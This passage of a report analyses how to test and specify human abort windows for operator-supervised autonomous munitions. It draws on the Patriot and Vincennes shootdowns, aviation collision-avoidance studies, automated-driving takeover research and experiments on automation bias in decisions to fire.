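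Designers face the same problem as testers. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that a system optimised for pilots who always respond in the same way can become less safe when real pilots deviate. They therefore assign probabilities to pilot responses. In adaptive stress testing, this would allow slow responses but penalise them for being unlikely, so the search would return one only if it was more likely than other ways to fail.

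The difficulty then lies in the rare, slow responses. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) simulates remote pilots of uncrewed aircraft with an average delay of 4 seconds, including the radio link, and a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds. The distribution has a long tail, so about one response in 72 takes more than 12 seconds. A symmetrical bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would make such a delay about 20 times rarer. Testers could not easily tell from a small experiment which distribution is right, because even with the long tail, about half of all samples of 50 responses would include none over 12 seconds.

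An operator's response also depends on the situation. Londner and Moss examined 80,955 radar recordings in which the first TCAS advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. Overall, 56 percent complied, but only 29 percent did so when the advisory was to reverse a climb or descent already under way. Many of the pilots who didn't comply had good reasons, because TCAS often alerts when aircraft are safely separated, and pilots who can see the other aircraft may choose not to follow the advisory.

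Londner and Moss then simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters with different pilot models. The estimated collision risk was lower when every pilot who received a climb or descend advisory had the same average chance of complying than when that chance depended on the encounter. The average overestimated compliance in the encounters where complying would have helped most. Wave-offs could have a similar problem if operators are slowest when the picture is unclear, because those are probably also the attacks they most need to stop. A search that draws the operator's delay and the quality of the picture independently would underestimate how often long delays and unclear pictures occur together.

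Aviation authorities partly avoid the problem by publishing results for more than one type of pilot response. In EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), ACAS Xa improved safety over TCAS by 16 to 24 percent when pilots followed their advisories, and by about 47 percent when one pilot did not. A weapons programme could likewise publish how often wave-offs succeed when the operator responds quickly, slowly or not at all.

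### Separating the machine's promise from the person's

A better solution is to leave the operator out of the first search. For each simulated attack, testers calculate the available time, which runs from when the alert appears on the screen to the intervention deadline. In the example with the 13-second alert, the available time is 10.2 seconds with no disturbance and 7.8 seconds when the screen and uplink are both late. It is at least nine seconds in 99.65 percent of attacks. The manufacturer can promise that figure, and testers can search for the most likely attacks that give the operator less time.

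The assumption about people then becomes a separate statement, such as that operators need no more than nine seconds in 95 attacks out of 100. Only experiments with people can test it. If both statements are true, wave-offs come in time in at least 94 attacks out of 100, even if operators tend to be slow when windows are short. When a wave-off fails in a trial, testers can see whether the operator had less time than promised or took longer than assumed.

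A second search can then include an operator who sends the order at any moment within the time the manufacturer promises, even in the last tenth of a second. Because the operator always acts within that time, any failure is attributable to the munition. Varying when the order is sent also exposes faults like the lost-link mode that cancels a recent wave-off.

Testers should also keep the two statements separate in their reports. If the statements are combined into one requirement, "if the operator responds in time, the attack stops", every run with a late operator passes automatically. A manufacturer could then pass almost every test by assuming that operators respond within half a second. Someone independent of the manufacturer should therefore set the assumed response time, and the report should give the share of runs in which the simulated operator met it.

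This approach works less well when the information changes while the operator is responding. If the munition's alert switches from a truck to a bus after six seconds, the operator nominally has nine seconds left but only three to judge the bus. The aircraft that crossed in altitude had the same problem, because each new advisory arrived while the pilot was still carrying out the previous one. The manufacturer would have to guarantee that the alert stays valid for as long as the operator needs, or restart the countdown whenever the alert changes.

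A machine's design also affects how quickly people respond. In Londner and Moss's data, 45 percent of pilots complied with TCAS alerts when approaching parallel runways, where the system tends to alert unnecessarily, compared with 62 percent elsewhere. Pilots on such approaches can often see the other aircraft, so false alarms may explain only part of the difference. But if a munition raises many false alarms, its operators could gradually come to need twelve seconds to respond, even though it still gives them the promised nine.

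## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Vincennes shootdown of 1988

Air defence crews have had short abort windows for decades, and official inquiries have reconstructed several mistaken attacks that nobody stopped. During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing everyone on board both aircraft. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all of the about 290 people on board.

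The inquiries' timelines can be used as traces to check the three wave-off requirements: abort orders take effect in time, alerts come early enough to act on, and the system releases no weapon after a wave-off. If these requirements capture what matters about human control, at least some of the shootdowns should violate them.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the aircraft. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which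 a friendly aircraft replies automatically, and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and launched a missile that killed both airmen instantly.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The classification criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado coming in to land met those criteria. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

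The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. After its own investigation, US Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

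It is less clear whether the crew ordered the shot or only let it happen. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that a Patriot in semi-automatic mode needs an operator's approval to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes the shot. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile, but Hawley's account suggests that Patriot units were already using automatic mode. Either way, the crew had about a minute to prevent the attack, but it believed the classification.

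### An order to get ready

Hawley writes that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a "second look" before any further shot. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Ten days after the first shootdown, electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. Two batteries misidentified the F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. CBS-11 News (2004) found evidence that friendly aircraft had also appeared on other crews' Patriot radars as incoming missiles, and an article reprinted by the AI Incident Database describes operators who wondered whether the targets on their screens were real.

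The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" to have the batteries prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure.

The interceptor, a PAC-3, flew towards a missile that did not exist. This type of Patriot missile switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and the seeker found the F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what the interceptor had hit.

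An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. To use that abort window, the director would have had to realise that a battery had fired, doubt the radar track and order the abort, all while the missile was in flight. Hawley does not give the flight time. According to NBC News, Central Command said in its published summary that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but it gave no details.

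### Hawley's findings on Patriot crews

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In 2004, an Army general asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley was not surprised by the shootdowns, because he had warned about automatic operation in a 1992 paper.

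Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in airspace full of aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for an operator to manage each step of an interception, and crews used the mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came away confident. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

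In Hawley's view, Patriot's automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence a decision. They mostly had to accept the whole process or stop it. Their training emphasised routine drills over judging ambiguous cases. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even though someone sits at the controls. In this report's terms, the abort window may be open when nobody present can use it.

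Hawley had argued against automatic mode for years, so he was not neutral. But a task force of the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005) reached similar conclusions. It found that IFF had performed very poorly, that air defence units shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the 2003 war. In a preface to Hawley's report, Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

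According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns were rare relative to the number of flights, at one per 20,500 sorties, but they made up two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts. When the computer classified a target as a missile, an operator therefore had much more reason to doubt it than the error rate per sortie would suggest.

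### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, recorded much of what followed. The table draws on the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Distances are in nautical miles, and times without seconds are approximate.

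| Time (GMT) | Distance | Recorded altitude (ft) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The ship's radar detects the airliner |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The captain gets permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft does not turn away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
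| After 06:53:45 | 15 to 12 | Over 11,000 | An operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | 12 | 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits the airliner |

The airliner climbed throughout, inside its assigned air corridor, and its IFF sent a type of code that civilian aircraft use. The ship's computer recorded all of this correctly. According to Fogarty, if the captain had relied on the computer alone, he might not have fired.

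The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 because of an IFF reply that probably came from another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner near Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection marker followed the airliner, but the area from which the equipment accepted replies stayed near the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground may have answered. One officer jumped up and told the captain that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the F-14 label remained.

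Fogarty's team could not fully explain the reports of a descent. The operator may have confused the aircraft's distance, which was falling, with its altitude. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Three others on watch supported the operator's report, though perhaps not independently. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking his console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

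Crew members' memories also differed from the recordings. One remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet and six miles away, but it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile had hit it. Without the recordings, investigators might have concluded that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. However, the system kept no record of what the captain and his two main advisers did at their consoles.

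### All three requirements, mostly satisfied

| Requirement | Tornado | F/A-18 | Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abort order takes effect in time | Untested, no abort order | Untested, no abort order | Untested, no abort order |
| An alert comes early enough | Met, by about a minute | Unclear | Met, by several minutes |
| No release follows a wave-off | Untested, no wave-off | Broken only if standby counts as a wave-off | Untested, no wave-off |

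None of the inquiries describes an abort order that came too late or that a weapon failed to execute. Two of the three requirements are therefore satisfied almost everywhere only because nothing triggered them.

On the alert requirement, both crews had far more time than the 11 seconds in the invented munition's time budget. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado knew about the supposed missile for about a minute. The captain of the Vincennes knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. After he turned the key, an officer still had to press a firing button, which he did 14 seconds later, and the first missile left the ship three seconds after that. Nobody on board had a reason to stop the launch, although there was time to do so.

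These alerts warned the crews about a threat, whereas the munition's requirement calls for a warning that the weapon is about to attack. The difference matters for the F/A-18 because the tactical director knew that the radar showed a missile, but apparently not that the next order would start an attack. If only a warning of the coming launch counts, the Patriot may well have failed the requirement. Testers would need to know the time between that warning, if there was one, and the last moment to abort.

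The third requirement depends on what standby meant. Standby prevented attacks from starting instead of breaking them off, so strictly the requirement does not apply. But commanders were using standby for much the same purpose, to stop the system from firing until a person had taken another look. A requirement written for that purpose would say:

`always (launchers return to ready → no release until operator authorises this target)`

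The F/A-18 shootdown breaks this rule, and so would any successful shot against a real ballistic missile made the same way. The safeguard was therefore far from how automatic mode worked.

### What a search could have found

The F/A-18 failure is the easiest to find by testing combinations of modes and commands, because two modes and two launcher settings give only four cases.

| Mode | Launchers | Response to a false missile track |
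|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | Waits for the operator to authorise a launch |
| Automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Automatic | Ready | Launches unless the operator stops it |

A test that started in the third row with a false track and then sent the "ready" command would have ended in a launch that nobody had authorised. Separate tests of standby and automatic mode would have found both working as designed. To show that the missile could hit a passing aircraft, the simulation would also have needed a model of the missile's seeker and some friendly aircraft. Even then, it could not have shown that an officer would say "ready" to mean only "prepare".

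To find the Tornado failure, testers would have had to vary flight paths and IFF faults instead of delays. The pilot was following the published speeds and heights for returning to base, so testers could have simulated the same approach past a Patriot battery. They would have found the failure once they switched off the aircraft's encrypted IFF and left the other codes out of the battery. Without those codes, the battery had no backup when an aircraft's encrypted IFF failed. The tested requirement would have had no time limit, only that the computer never classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile.

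Testers searching the Vincennes's equipment for faults could have found the IFF reply from the wrong place, and might also have found a hazard in how ships numbered radar contacts. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, then adopted 4131, the number another US ship had given it. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for an aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes briefly selected that aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots. After the shootdown, the Vincennes reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the recordings show about 385. The similarity between the two speeds may be a coincidence, and the investigators ruled out a mix-up of contacts in the data link. But testers can look for numbers being reused so soon, because an operator who asks about the old number gets accurate data about the wrong aircraft.

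A search that varied only the equipment's behavior would not have produced the false reports of a descent, because the equipment showed the correct altitude. Testers could add operators who sometimes misread a number, but they would have to know how such errors spread from one operator to another. If four people each independently misread the altitude once in 100 times, all four will be wrong together once in 100 million times. If three of them believe whatever altitude the fourth shouts, all four will be wrong once in 100 times.

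According to Hawley, some operational tests between the two Iraq wars produced the same kinds of incidents as in 2003, but the Army did not act on them. He blames a development process in which most of the serious evaluation comes when the design is nearly finished and there is little time or money to change it. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise uses the Vincennes and Patriot cases to argue that the way armed forces buy and develop software contributes to accidents.

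### Would more time or better displays have helped?

Time and displays still matter, even though the crews made mistakes. Under less pressure, the crews might have checked more, and a clearer screen might have shown them what to check. The evidence for this differs among the three cases.

The British board's finding on the Tornado, that a delay would probably have led the computer to correct itself, supports the case for more time. But the crew already had about a minute and had learned to engage early, so a longer abort window would have helped only if they had used it to wait. A better rule might have required crews to hold fire until the last moment when a launch could still protect the battery, though a real anti-radiation missile could then destroy the radar if the interceptor missed. A working link to headquarters might have helped more, because the board thought a wider view of the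 airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

The F/A-18 shootdown is the clearest case for better displays. A warning such as "launchers will fire automatically when ready", with a request for confirmation, would have addressed both of Hawley's explanations, that the director did not know which mode the system was in or forgot. Confirmation would delay firing by a few seconds in a real missile attack, but commanders had already accepted a delay when they put the launchers on standby. It is harder to say whether extra time alone would have helped, because nobody has published how long the false track lasted.

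The captain of the Vincennes gave himself more time by waiting to fire. He could have fired, with permission, when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited until it was about 12 miles away. The wait lasted more than a minute, and the false reports of a descent arrived during it. He could not have waited much longer without accepting more risk. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that the captain had to fire before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles. It reached ten miles about 15 seconds after he turned the key. A defensive weapon therefore has a latest useful moment for firing as well as a deadline for aborting, and the operator's time for judgment has to come before the latest useful moment for firing.

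Better displays could have helped more. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to read it from small console displays. Crowe recommended examining a way to mark aircraft as "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. This might have helped someone contradict the reports that the plane was descending, though the captain was concentrating on the gunboats and his adviser had ignored a correct number in front of him.

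Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude had mattered. Crowe thought this one piece of information probably didn't settle the decision, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, even a perfect altitude display might not have saved the airliner.

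The two Patriot crews trusted a computer that was wrong, while the Vincennes crew relied on one another's spoken reports even though the ship's computer had the correct data. Training crews to doubt the computer could have helped in Iraq, but it would have been the wrong training for the Vincennes, where the captain needed someone to check the spoken reports against the recorded data. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence, address only the Patriot crews' kind of mistake.

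### What the armed forces changed

The Vincennes investigators recommended that the IFF listening area move with the selected aircraft and that missile exercises include drones flying like airliners. Crist suggested measuring how people perform under stress in battle simulations. He also ordered a correction to guidance that labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which made civilian flights suspect from the start.

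The inquiry found that no US personnel were negligent or culpable, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the inquiry faulted the captain's adviser for not checking the information he passed on. But the defense secretary directed Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure, according to a memo in the US Department of Defense report.

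After the Tornado's loss, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control over Patriot's main actions, with new software, displays and training to support it.

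The most drastic change came right after the second Patriot shootdown, when the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for them to get this approval, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how the extra step would have affected the defence against them. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

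The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. But training had not become much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

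Friendly fire remained a problem on warships too. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile. The pilot ejected. Ninety-two seconds later, the ship fired at a second F/A-18 and missed, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had just taken over and did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning. Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

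A timing requirement for stopping an attack could have applied in this case. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile at 11:25 p.m., and the ship fired its two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. Soon after the officer noticed the markings, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Testers could measure how long such a warning takes to reach the person who can stop the next launch, from the moment anyone in the group recognises the mistake. A warning that takes longer than 92 seconds comes too late for the second aircraft.

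## Experiments on people asked to take over from or overrule a machine

In the shootdowns, crews who had time to hold their fire attacked because they were wrong about the target. Testers therefore need to know how often operators decide correctly, as well as how long they take. Most of the evidence on time comes from drivers of automated cars who have to take back control. Evidence on the quality of decisions comes mainly from experiments in which people can follow or reject a machine's advice.

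### Ten seconds to take the wheel

Car regulators have already set a minimum time for ordinary people to respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that steer and control their speed within a motorway lane, at up to 130 kilometres per hour, without further input from the driver. If the car cannot continue, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over.

| Time after the demand starts | What the car does if the driver does not respond |
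|---|---|
| 0 s | Keeps driving, and switches off films and other entertainment on its own displays |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre |
| Afterwards | Turns on the hazard lights, brakes at no more than about 4 m/s² and stops |

The minimum risk manoeuvre usually ends with the car stopped in its lane, or on the hard shoulder if it can change lanes by itself. The driver can still take over while the car is braking. The car may skip the ten-second wait if there is a severe failure, such as a loss of power.

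If a driver misses the deadline, the car should stop without crashing. When a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. When it knows about a problem in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop in time even if the driver never responds. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers 361 metres during a ten-second wait and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². The demand has to come at least 524 metres before the problem, unless the car slows down during the wait.

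The United Nations also requires the car to check beforehand that the driver could respond. Within the last 30 seconds, the car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. If a driver faints just after passing the check, the car could travel for 55 seconds, or almost two kilometres at top speed, before it begins to stop.

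With an operator-supervised weapon, by contrast, the attack goes ahead if the operator does not respond. A weapons rule that copied only the ten seconds would therefore leave out the part that protects people when nobody answers. The availability check would be easier to copy. A munition could be built not to start a dive unless the console had recently detected signs that somebody was watching the screen, although a person can watch a screen and still misjudge what is on it.

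### What the rules of 2026 add

These figures come from the version in force since January 2023. A Council of the EU document listed Regulation 157 among the rules the UN's vehicle forum might amend in June 2026. That month the forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026).

The new rules separate systems that need a "fallback user", who has to take over on request, from systems that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, a system that needs a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before handing over control. If the user fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. One of the two legal texts, draft UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July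 that the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a transport safety group are trying to tighten the handover rules, according to summaries of their proposals on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. One of their complaints is that the text does not clearly define when a handover initiated by the system begins, a problem that also arises in testing an abort window. The group proposes that an advance notice to the driver should not count as the start.

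The draft already considers where users are looking when judging whether they are "suitably engaged". The group also proposes requiring that users be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. If they had not done so when the time ran out, the car would bring itself to a safe state. Under Regulation 157, a driver can take over just by holding the wheel and steering, whether or not the steering makes sense.

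### How long drivers take

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads or plays a game while the car drives itself. Then an alarm sounds, perhaps because two crashed vehicles are blocking the lane. Researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. It collected 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of the variation came from circumstances that weapon designers also control, at least in part.

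| Change in the experiment | Effect on average takeover time (s) |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 |
| A visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 |
| An alert with sound instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 |

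The figures for closed eyes, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Even so, an alert that only lights up on the operator's screen looks like a poor choice. The invented munition's time budget allows the operator 1.5 seconds to notice the alert, so another 1.4 seconds would nearly double that step.

Drivers took longer to take over when they had a larger time budget, which makes the results harder to use. The time budget is the time from the request until the car reaches the obstacle or the limit of what it can handle. Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 earlier studies in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of that review, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds with a budget of 3 seconds, 2.05 with 4, 2.69 with 6 and 3.04 with 7. In a later experiment by other researchers, participants who had a 60-second countdown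 took 19.8 seconds.

People who take 20 seconds of a 60-second countdown could probably have responded sooner. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. A weapons tester who gives operators a long window may overestimate how much time they need. If the window is very short, operators will respond quickly, but some may press the key before they have looked properly.

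### Why the spread matters more than the average

Eriksson and Stanton also ran their own experiment, in which 26 drivers in a simulator took back control at 70 miles per hour with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond.

The relevant measure for a deadline is the share of responses that come after it. The table compares three invented groups of operators, each with a nine-second window. Their response times follow log-normal distributions, which have a long tail of slow responses, as human response times usually do.

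| Group | Average (s) | Standard deviation (s) | Too late at 9 s | Window needed for 95% | Window needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 | 1 | 0.6% | 7.8 s | 8.7 s |
| Variable | 6 | 3 | 14% | 11.7 s | 16.1 s |
| Fast but variable | 5 | 3 | 9% | 10.7 s | 15.6 s |

The steady and variable groups have the same average response time, but the variable operators miss the deadline about 24 times as often. Making them more consistent helps much more than cutting a second from their average. A programme that reports only "operators respond in six seconds" therefore omits the variation in response times, which is needed to judge whether its abort window is long enough.

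In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, slower groups usually also varied more, with a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the standard deviation. Anything that slows operators down, such as a second task, is therefore likely to lengthen the slow tail of the distribution as well. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), by two of the same researchers, points out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The average hides the responses that cause accidents, and many takeover studies, with about 20 participants each, are too small to catch them reliably.

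Newer research has not produced a time budget that suits every driver. Liang (2025) finds in the systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that differences between drivers make it hard to set a sufficient one. Two earlier reviewers considered less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver. Another team of reviewers thought ten seconds seemed adequate but added that the driver's state and the situation also matter.

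### Drivers regain control before they understand the situation

Takeover time ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. By then the driver's hands and feet are in place, but the driver may not know what is in the next lane. Martens and Zhang stress that their meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. Drivers given more time tend to take over more slowly but better, so a slow response does not necessarily mean a poor takeover.

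Lu, Coster and de Winter tried to measure understanding directly in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each scene, participants placed the other cars on a top-down view and estimated their relative speeds. Participants placed the cars more accurately as scenes lengthened to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

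The typical driver in the meta-analysis began to steer or brake several seconds before participants in this experiment could reliably say where the other cars were. The comparison is rough because the tasks and people differed, but it suggests that an operator might give a quick abort order before understanding the situation. For example, an operator might find the key in two seconds but need ten more to work out that a truck is civilian.

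In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) drew on this research when it proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI cites the experiment with traffic scenes and argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about seven.

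The proposal has an advantage over "appropriate levels of human judgment" because a test can show that a weapon violates it. But the evidence for five seconds is weaker than ARI implies. Lu and colleagues tested three seconds and seven but nothing in between, and the levelling off at seven applies to the cars' positions, not their speeds. Participants also only had to remember a scene, not decide whether anyone in it was a lawful target. In support of its case, ARI claims that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds in the Tornado shootdown, but the British inquiry found that the operator had about a minute.

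ARI describes five seconds as the lower end of what might work, and says that operators also need training, a suitable display and a command culture that encourages them to question the machine. This is a fair description of a minimum, but manufacturers might treat it as a target. The invented munition's operator needs 8.2 seconds to notice an alert, decide and send an order, so this operator could not stop a weapon that gave five seconds every time.

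### Random advice on whether to fire

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one in a laboratory and one online, on what people do when a machine disagrees with a decision they have made. The 558 participants saw a rapid series of aerial images, each with a symbol that marked the people below as enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried and decide whether to fire a missile.

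A robot then gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answers. When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their identification and their decision to fire, and their accuracy fell substantially. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference. Participants trusted a more humanlike robot modestly more.

Suppose an operator correctly identifies 70 targets in 100, and a machine giving random advice disagrees with all 100 identifications. If the operator gives way in 60 percent of cases, 42 correct answers become wrong and 18 wrong ones become correct. That leaves 46 correct answers, slightly fewer than the 50 expected from tossing a coin.

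But deferring to a machine is sometimes the better choice. If the machine were right 90 percent of the time and its errors were independent of the operator's, the operator would be right in only about one disagreement in five. The participants saw each image only briefly and could not check it again, so they had little reason to be confident in their own judgments, but they were wrong to trust a machine without knowing how reliable it was.

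The experiment also tested advice rather than a veto. Participants decided before they heard from the robot, whereas the operator of a munition that attacks by default sees the machine's choice first and may never form an independent opinion. An operator who does nothing could be agreeing, hesitating or looking at the wrong screen, so a test of vetoes needs some other way to find out what the operator thought.

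### Who follows the machine

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied how automation bias varies between people. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system.

Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to follow it too readily, and that tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make new operators trust a system more without teaching them when it fails.

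The difficulty of the task mattered too, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent or tested. That last result is a problem for weapons testers because a munition that passes its trials will be known to have passed them, and its operators may then veto less often than the operators in the trials did. The United Nations regulation on driver assistance systems, which a driver must supervise constantly, rests on a similar concern that drivers trust such a system more and supervise it less as its performance improves.

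### Sixteen missiles and one operator

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, has studied people who supervise weapons in flight. For *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulator. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and had to redirect some to urgent targets that appeared during the flight, while handling other tasks.

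With 16 missiles, performance fell significantly on three measures, and participants knew less about what was happening. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance drops once an operator is busy about 70 percent of the time. If that held for the invented munition, whose operator needs 8.2 seconds per alert, alerts should average no more than one every 11.7 seconds.

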